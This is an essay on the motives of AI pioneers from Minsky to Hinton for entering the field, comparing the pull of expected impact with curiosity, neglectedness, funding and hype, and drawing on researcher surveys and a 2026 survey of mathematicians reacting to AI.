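Marvin Minsky, who entered Harvard in 1946, later recalled that as a student he saw only three interesting problems in science. Genetics was interesting because nobody knew how it worked, but he wasn't sure it was profound. The problems of physics seemed "profound and solvable". Intelligence seemed "hopelessly profound", and he couldn't remember considering anything else worth doing.

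He thought physics was the more feasible of the two deep subjects, but he chose intelligence. He knew from his friend Andrew Gleason, a young mathematician, what a feasible problem looked like. Gleason was working on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics and had a plan with three steps of three years each, while nobody had such a plan for intelligence. Gleason and two others finished in about five years.

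Minsky also told a less flattering version. In *The careers I didn't choose*, recorded for Web of Stories in 2011, he went through the fields he had considered and found someone better in each. In mathematics, Gleason could do in a few hours what might take Minsky a few months, and "the second best mathematician is really a waste of resources". In physics, there was Richard Feynman. But in *My career was based on cowardice*, Minsky said that there wasn't much competition in the new psychology of thinking, and that two young professors in the field, George Miller and J. C. R. Licklider, treated him as an equal.

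The two versions are compatible. Intelligence attracted him because it was a deep problem, and he thought he could contribute because he lacked rivals. Effective altruists now call the second consideration neglectedness. He took it too far, though. Gleason could work on only one problem at a time, so a mathematician a hundred times slower could still prove things Gleason would never get round to.

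He gave students similar advice in Electronic Design's *In AI, Robotics, And Any Field, Stand Alone To Stand Apart* (2008). When he started on neural networks, only four other researchers were working on them. By 2008 there were thousands. Since interesting discoveries came only every few years, he reckoned each researcher had less than one chance in 1,000 of making a significant contribution. His estimate assumes that the number of discoveries doesn't depend on the number of researchers. A student who followed the advice in 2008 would have avoided neural networks about four years before AlexNet.

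In the summer of 1951, with a couple of thousand dollars that Miller had found for him, Minsky and a physics student named Dean Edmonds built one of the first learning machines. It had about 300 vacuum tubes and stored what it learned in the positions of 40 control knobs. A simulated rat wandered through a maze at random, and whenever it made a correct choice, the machine turned its own knobs to make that choice more likely next time. Minsky hoped that a big enough network might learn to imagine things before doing them. He eventually concluded that either the idea was wrong or the machine would need at least thousands of neurons, and perhaps millions (AlexNet had 650,000), which he couldn't afford to build. He had chosen his field without regard to feasibility, but he changed his method because this one seemed infeasible.

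Marvin Minsky was not risking very much. He had a three-year fellowship at Harvard that let him work on anything, and his theorems had earned his colleagues' respect. In Academy of Achievement's *Marvin Minsky, Ph.D*, he remembered people telling each other that an idea of his might sound nutty, but that he was a good mathematician. From about 1963 the US government gave him a million dollars a year, and until the mid-1970s he never had to choose between two projects because he could pay for both.

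None of these accounts mentions what thinking machines would do to society. Minsky did come to believe that they would surpass people. Winston (2016), a former student who succeeded him as director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that Minsky had no patience with anyone who doubted this, and that the field might have foundered without him. But Minsky seems to have chosen the problem because it was deep and almost nobody was working on it.

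### Schmidhuber's better physicist

Jürgen Schmidhuber grew up in Bavaria and wanted to become a physicist to solve the riddles of the universe. As a teenager he thought of something "even grander". In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he described it as building a machine that would learn to become a much better physicist than he could ever hope to be. That way he might multiply his "tiny little bit of creativity into infinity".

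Minsky avoided physics because other people were better at it. Schmidhuber planned to get round the same difficulty with a machine that would be better than everybody. This argument from leverage is strong if the machine is possible. To use invented numbers, if the machine did as much physics in a year as 10,000 physicists do in their careers, someone who brought it forward by 53 minutes would contribute as much as one physicist does in a career.

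The argument gives no reason to think that anyone can build the machine. It also holds only if having the answers is what matters. Someone who wants the pleasure of working them out would gain nothing from a machine that found them first.

In The Nomad's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, an interview he gave at 60, Schmidhuber said he had been predicting since the 1970s that AI could be achieved in his lifetime. Many fellow computer scientists thought it would take far longer, perhaps millennia. According to his university biography, USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, his main goal since he was about 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself, "then retire".

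This ambition is better documented than most that researchers recall. In a Bloomberg profile excerpted in *AGI in the Alps* (2018), Schmidhuber's younger brother Christof remembers hearing about it on long family drives through the Alps. It also appears in Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), which argued that no small number of algorithms could capture the essence of learning, because a learner needs many strategies for different situations. He proposed to evolve programs by mutation and selection, and then to apply the same process to itself, so that it would find better ways of evolving programs. In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber (2017) calls this the first concrete design for an AI that improves itself recursively, and describes Good's 1965 paper as informal remarks on the same idea.

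His later work shows that a method can be possible in theory but far from feasible. In 2003 he described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change would be useful. Marcus Hutter, a researcher in his laboratory, had just found a method that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best program for it, apart from a fixed delay while it searches for proofs. Schmidhuber's slides illustrate the delay with a method that takes n³ + 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, where n is the size of the problem. In the theory, this counts as equal to a method that takes n³ steps, because the extra 10¹⁰⁰⁰ doesn't grow with n. If n is 1,000, a computer can do the n³ steps, a billion of them, in about a second, but no computer will ever finish the other 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

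Schmidhuber admitted that this made such methods useless for everyday problems, so his group also trained neural networks, which came with no guarantee. Their best-known design, long short-term memory, later handled speech recognition and translation on billions of phones. He still expected a great deal from the theory. Around 2011, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said the chance was high "for the next few decades" that an AI could improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within days. His main reason was that some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". One commenter suspected a general bias among researchers toward thinking that their own approach will probably work, and that if it doesn't, nobody else's will.

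Schmidhuber told Deutsche Telekom in *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that anyone who builds a real AI has resolved all the other problems too, since the AI can go on to solve them. But in the 2011 answers he called attempts to guarantee friendly AIs doomed, because users would give the machines many conflicting goals. He went ahead anyway, which is hard to justify by expected value unless he thought the gains would outweigh the harm.

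### Hassabis and the stuck physicists

Demis Hassabis reasoned in much the same way. Physics was his favourite subject until university. In his late teens he read *Dreams of a Final Theory*, by the physicist Steven Weinberg, and realised that physicists had not got very far with their hardest problems. He said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that they might need more intelligence, perhaps in the form of a smart tool, so working on AI first seemed "more fruitful" than physics. According to his Academy profile, he later gave DeepMind the mission of solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else".

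Schmidhuber compared himself with a machine, whereas Hassabis's argument depends on the state of physics. If the best physicists are stuck, one more will probably make little difference, but a new tool might help a lot. The argument holds only if they are stuck for lack of intelligence. Some theories of quantum gravity may be testable only with experiments that nobody can afford, and a cleverer theorist would face the same problem.

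"Obviously I didn't know it could be done in my lifetime," Hassabis said of AI in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), but it was obvious to him that AI was "the biggest thing". Some of his professors were sceptical, especially about pursuing it in a company, but he never cared, because he was going to do it "no matter what".

Demis Hassabis told Fortune that playing chess seriously as a child got him "thinking about thinking", and that AI appealed to him partly as a way to understand the human mind. Before co-founding DeepMind in 2010, he programmed AI for games and took a doctorate in the neuroscience of memory and imagination, work that would have been valuable even if general AI had proved impossible.

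He is much stricter about feasibility when he picks problems for AI to work on. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he lists what a problem needs before DeepMind will take it on:

- It has an enormous number of possible answers, too many to check one by one.
- There is enough data to learn which answers are plausible, or a simulator that can generate more.
- It has a clear objective for the search to maximise or minimise.

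Demis Hassabis also required that solving a problem have a huge impact, ideally by opening up new branches of research. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all his conditions. An average protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, and biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from those structures to predict the rest. DeepMind then published predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry.

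Those conditions are close to Hamming's rule that an important problem needs a reasonable attack. General AI would not have met them when Hassabis was a teenager, because nobody could say exactly what the objective was. The plan to use AI on other problems has clearly worked in biology. Progress in physics has been slower. In early 2026 Hassabis said that some of the questions he started with, about time, gravity and the quantum world, had seen little progress in over fifty years.

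### Legg's forecast and Amodei's delay

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, made a forecast before he made his choice. Around 2001 he was working as a software engineer and read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he came away believing two of its claims, that computing power would grow exponentially for at least a few decades and that the world's data would too. He then reasoned as follows:

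1. The more computing power and data there are, the more valuable an algorithm that can make use of them becomes.
2. People therefore have a growing incentive to look for such algorithms, and will probably find some.
3. Better algorithms make computing power and data more valuable in turn, which attracts more investment in both.
4. In the 2020s, it should become possible to train a machine on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.
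5. Big advances should start around then, and eventually lead to AGI.

Even if the hardware estimates by Moravec and Bostrom were correct, someone still had to find the right program. Legg's second step gives a reason to expect that someone would, but it does not prove it. People have had a strong incentive to build fusion power stations for seventy years and have not yet succeeded.

He settled on a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2011 he published the forecast as a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, and gave it a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. If the curve starts in 2011, its spread (σ) comes from the ratio of those two waiting times, 17 and 14 years:

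σ² = ln(17/14) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.13, so σ ≈ 0.36

That puts the halfway point at about 2027, and 90% of the probability between 2020 and 2040. The forecast is very confident, given that the experts' published dates had a standard deviation of 26 years.

Legg acted on it in 2003 by beginning a doctorate under Hutter at the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber was a director. He had little to give up, having spent two and a half years as a database programmer. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked what he had learned from his early jobs, and Legg answered that a regular job in a regular office was "totally and absolutely not for me". He hoped to invent a powerful AGI before he died and have it make the world much better. He also wanted to contribute to AI safety, but he didn't expect to achieve much because he thought the problem was so tricky.

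Most researchers did not take Legg's forecast seriously. He told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had both thought he was "pretty crazy" but no longer did. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, he still gave a 50% chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028. He defines this as a machine that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can.

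Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took longer to commit to AI. He studied physics, then took a doctorate in biophysics. He has said that biology came to seem too complex for human researchers to master alone, and that AI looked like the only technology that might close the gap. This is Hassabis's argument applied to a different science. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety, but Amodei didn't start his first job in AI, at the Chinese company Baidu, until late 2014.

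Amodei had probably heard the case for AI years before he made it his career. When he made that choice, AlexNet was two years old and neural networks clearly worked. Waiting made the choice much safer, so he took less of a risk than Legg, who started his doctorate when most of the field considered neural networks a dead end.

### Licklider and Engelbart: better tools for people

Licklider, the psychologist who had befriended Minsky at Harvard, accepted that machines might eventually outthink people, but chose to work on how people and computers could think together. He argued in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that before then, the two would make the main intellectual advances together for a fairly long time. People would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the answers, while computers did the routine work in between.

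In 1957 Licklider kept a record of what he did during his working hours. About 85% of the time he had thought of as thinking went on preparing to think, by doing things like looking up information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent hours converting the results of several experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he could have worked up to nearly seven times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15). His record covers only one person's work, but it gave him a specific gain to aim for, which nobody in AI had.

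An Air Force study had guessed that machines would do little serious thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop a human-computer partnership and 15 to use it before machines could manage alone, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". His choice to work on the partnership makes sense either way, because people would have better tools for at least ten years, and the tools would be far more useful if the period lasted 500. An AI researcher who expected to wait 500 years would not have lived to see the result.

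Licklider did not have to commit himself entirely to this. In 1962 he went to Washington to run computing research for the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military agency that later cut its AI funding. He funded computers that many people could use at once, and also AI, including the million dollars a year for Minsky.

By late 2026 his interim had lasted more than sixty years, and it may not be over.

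Douglas Engelbart asked more directly than any of the others how he could do the most good. In December 1950 he was 25 and newly engaged, with a steady job as an electrical engineer in California. He realised that he had no further goals, and decided to look for the career that would contribute most to mankind. He considered joining an existing campaign, but such campaigns could backfire. He remembered reading about people who rid a region of malaria, after which the population grew so fast that it wore out the soil and went hungry again.

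Douglas Engelbart concluded that the world's problems were growing more complex and urgent faster than people were getting better at dealing with them. Improving that ability would therefore help with every other problem. He knew from his work as a Navy radar technician that electronics could draw on a screen, and he pictured people working through problems together at screens connected to a computer.

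Engelbart's reasoning was very close to the argument from generality. Like Schmidhuber and Hassabis, he wanted to improve the ability that solves all the other problems, but in people rather than in a machine. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defines this goal as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He treated the person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system, so that a change in any part could improve the whole. To illustrate the effect of tools, he taped a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write with it. If writing had always been that slow, people would have drafted and revised their ideas differently, and he expected much faster tools to change how they worked too.

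Engelbart's choice to work on tools took less faith than choosing AI, because even a small improvement is useful. He still had trouble persuading people, and his team lost its funding, but its mouse and hypertext eventually reached billions of people. AI produced nothing comparable until decades later.

### Hinton's curiosity about the brain

Geoffrey Hinton wanted to understand the brain, not to transform society. By his own account, he became interested in it as a schoolboy in the 1960s, when a friend told him that memories might be spread across the brain, much as every part of a hologram stores the whole image. At Cambridge he tried physiology, philosophy and psychology, and decided that none of them could explain how the brain worked. He worked for a while as a carpenter, then started a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, where he simulated networks of neurons on a computer to find out how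 real ones might learn. His supervisor had recently lost faith in neural networks and kept urging him to work on something else.

Hinton persisted with neural networks for about forty years before AlexNet. He thought the brain had to learn somehow by changing the strengths of its connections, so a method of this kind must exist. He expected the method to work eventually, but he did not expect a general thinking machine soon. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that it would arrive "no sooner than 2070", and that he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

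He thought success was distant and probably harmful, which would have been a reason to stop for someone who chose by expected value. But curiosity doesn't depend on success being near or beneficial. Minsky and Sutskever had some of the same curiosity, and it accounted for two of Sutskever's three reasons.

By 2023 Hinton had changed his mind about how soon AI would reach human level and how urgent the issue was. TIME reported that he now expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. He had wanted to explain how the brain works. Instead, the networks succeeded, but he had come to suspect that they learned differently from the brain, and possibly better.

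### The choices side by side

| Person | Main motive | How feasible AI seemed | Alternative rejected | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | A deep problem with few rivals | "Hopelessly profound" | Physics, mathematics, genetics | Machine intelligence |
| Schmidhuber | A machine that would do better physics | Possible in his lifetime | Physics | Self-improving AI |
| Hassabis | A tool for all of science, and curiosity about the mind | Unknown | Physics | General AI, by way of games and neuroscience |
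| Legg | A machine that would improve the world | 50% by 2028 | Ordinary programming jobs | A doctorate in AI, then DeepMind |
| Amodei | Biology too complex for people alone | Promising by 2014 | Biology | AI, after AlexNet |
| Licklider | Freeing people from routine mental work | Likely in the end, at an unknown date | Waiting for machines to think alone | Human–computer partnership |
| Engelbart | The greatest contribution to mankind | His plan did not depend on it | Engineering, existing campaigns | Tools for human thinking |
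| Hinton | Understanding the brain | 2070 or later, as of 2015 | Physiology, philosophy, psychology | Neural networks |

Schmidhuber and Legg chose AI mainly because they thought success would be very valuable, and both expected to live to see it. Minsky and Hinton thought the problem was very hard or thinking machines were very far off, and chose the field out of curiosity. Licklider and Engelbart wanted to be useful but did not count on thinking machines arriving in time, so they picked work that would be useful sooner. In these cases, the prospect of a huge effect led people into AI when they also believed it was feasible or had some other reason to enjoy the attempt.

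Eight famous people are too few to establish a rule, and Hassabis fits this one only because he had both motives. He believed AI was the biggest thing he could work on, though he didn't know whether anyone would achieve it in his lifetime. He would also have done it "no matter what", so his choice didn't depend on the odds of success.

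## How far impact explains who entered the field

Most evidence about why people entered AI comes from their own accounts, given decades later. People tend to remember having expected what later happened, and interviewers seek out those who succeeded. Someone who tried neural networks in 2003, made no progress and went into banking would be just as informative, but is unlikely to be interviewed.

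Sutskever, Hassabis, Legg and Amodei all co-founded companies that benefit when investors and recruits believe AI will transform society. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, recommend scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. The founders' stake is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that their stories are false.

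People with a stake in AI have a reason to exaggerate how much its impact mattered to them, but dropout from the field could make impact seem less important than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 newcomers choose AI for its possible effects on society and 50 out of curiosity, and that after a disappointing decade 10 of the first group and 30 of the second remain. An interviewer who talks to all 40 will find that only a quarter came for the impact, although half of the newcomers did.

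### Evidence from the time of the choice

Letters, diaries or applications written before the outcome was known would be much better evidence, as would accounts by people who left the field. There is little such evidence from the early decades of AI. Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis is among the best, but it explains what he wanted to build more clearly than why. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting is an application, but its central conjecture is about whether AI was feasible, not how it would change society. Carmack gave his reasons in 2019, when he chose the field, but by then neural networks clearly worked.

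Some recent choices are better documented. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) describes an email from a high school student to Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics. The student wanted to become a mathematician but feared that AI models would "render us useless", and asked whether mathematics would lose some of its magic. Hairer answered that he thought mathematics was quite safe. Both wrote without knowing what AI would prove by the end of the year, so hindsight can't have shaped what they said.

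Further evidence from the time comes from Solomonoff, who complained in 1985 that graduate students were leaving general theory for expert systems. He thought too few people were working on general theory already, and he doubted that expert systems would lead to general intelligence because they imitated conscious reasoning. He suspected that the unconscious mind did much of the more interesting work and might operate quite differently.

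These students were already in AI, so they were more likely than most to have heard that a general thinking machine would change the world. If that prospect alone had been enough to decide their careers, expert systems should not have drawn so many of them away. But students who left could still have believed the claim. Solomonoff himself thought the general theory might take 50 years, while an expert system could be useful to a company almost immediately. His complaint is limited evidence, because he gave no figures for how many students had left and was partly complaining that he had too few colleagues. When he listed direct work on general theory, he named only Minsky's project and his own.

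### Curiosity, teachers and pay

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) is the most direct survey of motives. It was sent to 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at leading American universities between 2014 and 2018, and 254 replied. Between 64% and 70% of respondents called each of four things extremely important in a job: room to grow, good colleagues, interesting technical challenges and the freedom to pursue their own research. About half said the same of salary, location and having a positive effect on society.

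The survey also asked what had mattered most when they chose their first job after the doctorate. Social impact counted for less in that choice than in their view of an ideal job. The format of the questions may explain some of the difference, since people could call any number of things extremely important in an ideal job but could pick only five reasons for choosing the real one. Still, technical challenges and research freedom stayed near the top in both questions. Among US citizens, 42% picked social impact as one of their five reasons, so it was a common motive, though seldom the only one.

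These answers are about choosing an employer and don't show why the same people took up AI. Someone who had chosen AI for its impact might then compare jobs by the colleagues and salaries they offered.

Other surveys differ on how much pay matters, probably because they reached different people. ITMO News' *Status isn't everything* reports that 70% of the machine-learning specialists surveyed considered interesting tasks crucial when choosing a workplace, compared with 48% for a high salary. In a 2025 survey of AI professionals published by the technology company G42, 68% rated competitive pay as very important and 70% said the same of job security. Pay may explain a lot about who has joined AI since it became a large industry, but it is a poor explanation for why someone chose neural networks in 2003.

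The influence of admired teachers is harder to study. Sutskever found his method when he met Hinton, and Legg went to Switzerland to study under Hutter, but both had chosen AI before they met these teachers. A survey about mathematics, a related field, gives some idea of how common such influence is. eSchool News' *In a new survey, AI scores high as a math learning tool* (2026) reports that 57% of the students surveyed traced their interest in mathematics to the thrill of solving problems, 41% to an inspiring teacher, and a third to better university and career prospects. These figures total more than 100%, so some students must have had more than one motive, as Sutskever says he did.

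### How often scientists take risks

Sociologists have studied problem choice, the way scientists decide what to work on, without asking scientists for their reasons. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers that the US National Library of Medicine had labelled with the chemicals they concerned. They counted two chemicals as linked whenever both appeared in the same paper, then checked whether each link was already known, was new, or involved a chemical no earlier paper had covered.

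| Type of link | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations of papers following this strategy | Chance of success needed to break even, relative to repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | 100% |
| Connects two known chemicals for the first time | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% |
| Involves a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% |

The last column is the citations for a cautious paper divided by those for a riskier one. For new chemicals, this is 8.38 ÷ 12.90, or about 0.65. So if a cautious project has an 80% chance of producing a paper, a project on a new chemical needs a 52% chance to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues thought the real chance was probably lower, but they couldn't measure it because failed projects leave no papers to count. If they are right, a scientist who only wanted citations would almost always choose cautious projects.

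The shares hardly changed over 25 years, even though the ratio of untried links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Most of the untried links may have been worthless, but scientists didn't respond much to the growing choice.

Some scientists did take risks, and Foster and colleagues think they hoped for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had published new links more often than typical scientists. But scientists whose risks fail don't win prizes, so prizewinners could look unusually bold even if they had taken no more risks than anyone else.

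Connecting two chemicals for the first time is also a much smaller risk than spending a career on thinking machines. But the study raises a rival explanation, which is that someone may choose a field where success would be enormous because they want to be the person who succeeds. Testimony can easily hide this motive, because the desire to change society and the desire to be famous for it would attract someone to the same problem, and the first is more appealing to mention in an interview.

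Caution may also spread without anyone choosing it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) considers what happens as research groups form, train students and dissolve. Cautious scientists can teach their students to repeat what worked for them, but success from a risky idea is often hard to pass on, so over time more scientists will have had cautious teachers. Hinton is an exception, since he spent years training students in a risky method, and those students then made it work.

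### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Government money supported much of early AI research, so funding is an obvious alternative to impact as a reason for joining. But it may be surprisingly hard to get scientists to change direction by offering them money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted calls for research by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers explains that the NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million per call for a fairly narrow topic. Some scientists have already done similar work and others would have to move further from their own, so comparing who applies shows how much money it takes to make the move worthwhile.

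Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) gives the estimate from an earlier version of the paper. Moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which the abstract calls "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million. According to the American Economic Association, scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how closely a call matched their earlier work than on the amount of money on offer. Myers also found that more productive scientists tend to pursue these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

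If it costs that much to move medical researchers to a slightly different topic, it would presumably cost far more to turn an established physicist into an AI researcher. Students, by contrast, have few results and little equipment to abandon, and they have to learn new skills whichever field they choose. Military and government grants therefore probably enlarged AI mostly by paying for laboratories and student places, and much less by converting established scientists. This would also explain how expert systems could draw so many graduate students away from general theory.

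Minsky built his learning machine more than a decade before his large government grants began, so the money didn't bring him into AI. But it let him stay and hire other people, some of whom may have come because there was a job.

Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the field's history that AI's funders mostly wanted industrial benefits or military technology and cared little about artificial brains. A student in the 1970s could therefore have worked on a problem that interested the Pentagon, under a professor who wanted to understand the mind, without thinking much about how AI would change society.

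### Promises that raise money

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about the future affect the present. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that scientific ventures get much of their momentum from promises, especially before they have a useful product and while investors have to keep paying. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argues that promises turn into requirements. If a laboratory says it can build a translating machine and a ministry pays for one, the laboratory has to try, and a rival ministry may feel it needs one too.

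Nerlich (2017) explains that expectations of this kind are "performative" because describing a future leads people to take actions, such as investing, that help bring it about. People can join the same effort while expecting different things from it. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, a study of AI in humanitarian work, found that optimistic visions of AI motivated people to take part, but their apparent agreement hid many differences.

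On this view, the claim that AI would transform society was partly a way of attracting money and recruits. Galanos found some direct evidence that AI researchers use promises like this in interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly held between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Some were romantics who wanted to advance AI as a science, while others treated the hype as an opportunity and fitted their proposals to whatever the government wanted to fund. The interviewees also worried that hype could harm their research by making people expect, or fear, more than they could deliver.

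But a promise can be useful to the person making it and still be sincere. In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*) that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. He also said AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians do. That prediction could help him recruit, and OpenAI benefits if people believe its models are that powerful. Yet he had changed his own career to match what he was telling others, which is better evidence of sincerity than a grant proposal.

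The sociological argument also leaves the main claim partly intact. If a professor exaggerates AI's effects to attract students, and they join because they believe the exaggeration, then expected impact did draw them in, whatever the professor's motives. The objection would be stronger if the students had joined for the salary or the equipment and learned to talk about changing the world only later, when they needed grants of their own.

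### What AI researchers expect from AI

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published AI research. They invited 99,516 and analysed 4,260 replies. Of those who replied, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample was British, but the second gap is too large for this difference to matter much.

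AI researchers expect much more good from AI than other people do. Expected benefits may have drawn them to the field, but they may also have entered for other reasons and then come to think well of their own work, or pessimists may have left. The survey can't separate these explanations. That would require surveying the same people before they choose a field and again several years later.

Many researchers evidently expect AI to bring both high risks and high benefits without making artificial general intelligence (AGI) their goal. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the main American AI association, only 23% of whom prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The rest preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. In another survey they cite, of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the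 public.

UCL's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the 2024 survey, also found a sense among researchers that the technology is inevitable. Someone who believes this has less reason to join the field to make it happen, but they might still join to influence how it happens or to be there when it does.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers reveal little about why they entered the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers what they expected from advanced AI and how soon. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later round of the same survey. Both can show whether researchers expect large effects, but someone who firmly expects them may have entered the field because they liked programming.

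### Mathematicians reconsider their careers

By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In September and early October, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi news report on the survey, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*. About 76% felt less motivated to do research, and a similar share expected permanent university posts to become harder to get.

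The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so it may have attracted especially worried people. Brandenberger and colleagues say that it is not rigorous data collection. Almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds more results. As The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* points out, people who say they are more likely to leave may not do so.

Even so, the answers show that people choose differently once they can see AI succeeding. Sutskever and Legg had to guess whether AI would ever work, whereas many of these mathematicians were thinking of leaving their field because of what AI could already do. One had dropped at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a problem that an AI might then solve in one attempt. AI is affecting careers here, but mostly by pushing people out of mathematics, so this does little to explain what draws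 people into AI.

A few answers connect expected impact with the choice to enter the field. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only if the danger came to seem serious enough and there was a real chance of making a difference. This resembles the reasoning about scale and marginal contribution that early researchers rarely wrote down. Another was fairly relaxed about AI taking over the search for proofs: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Someone with that attitude might have been happy to follow Schmidhuber into AI, while a colleague who loves the struggle of finding a proof would have had a reason to stay away.
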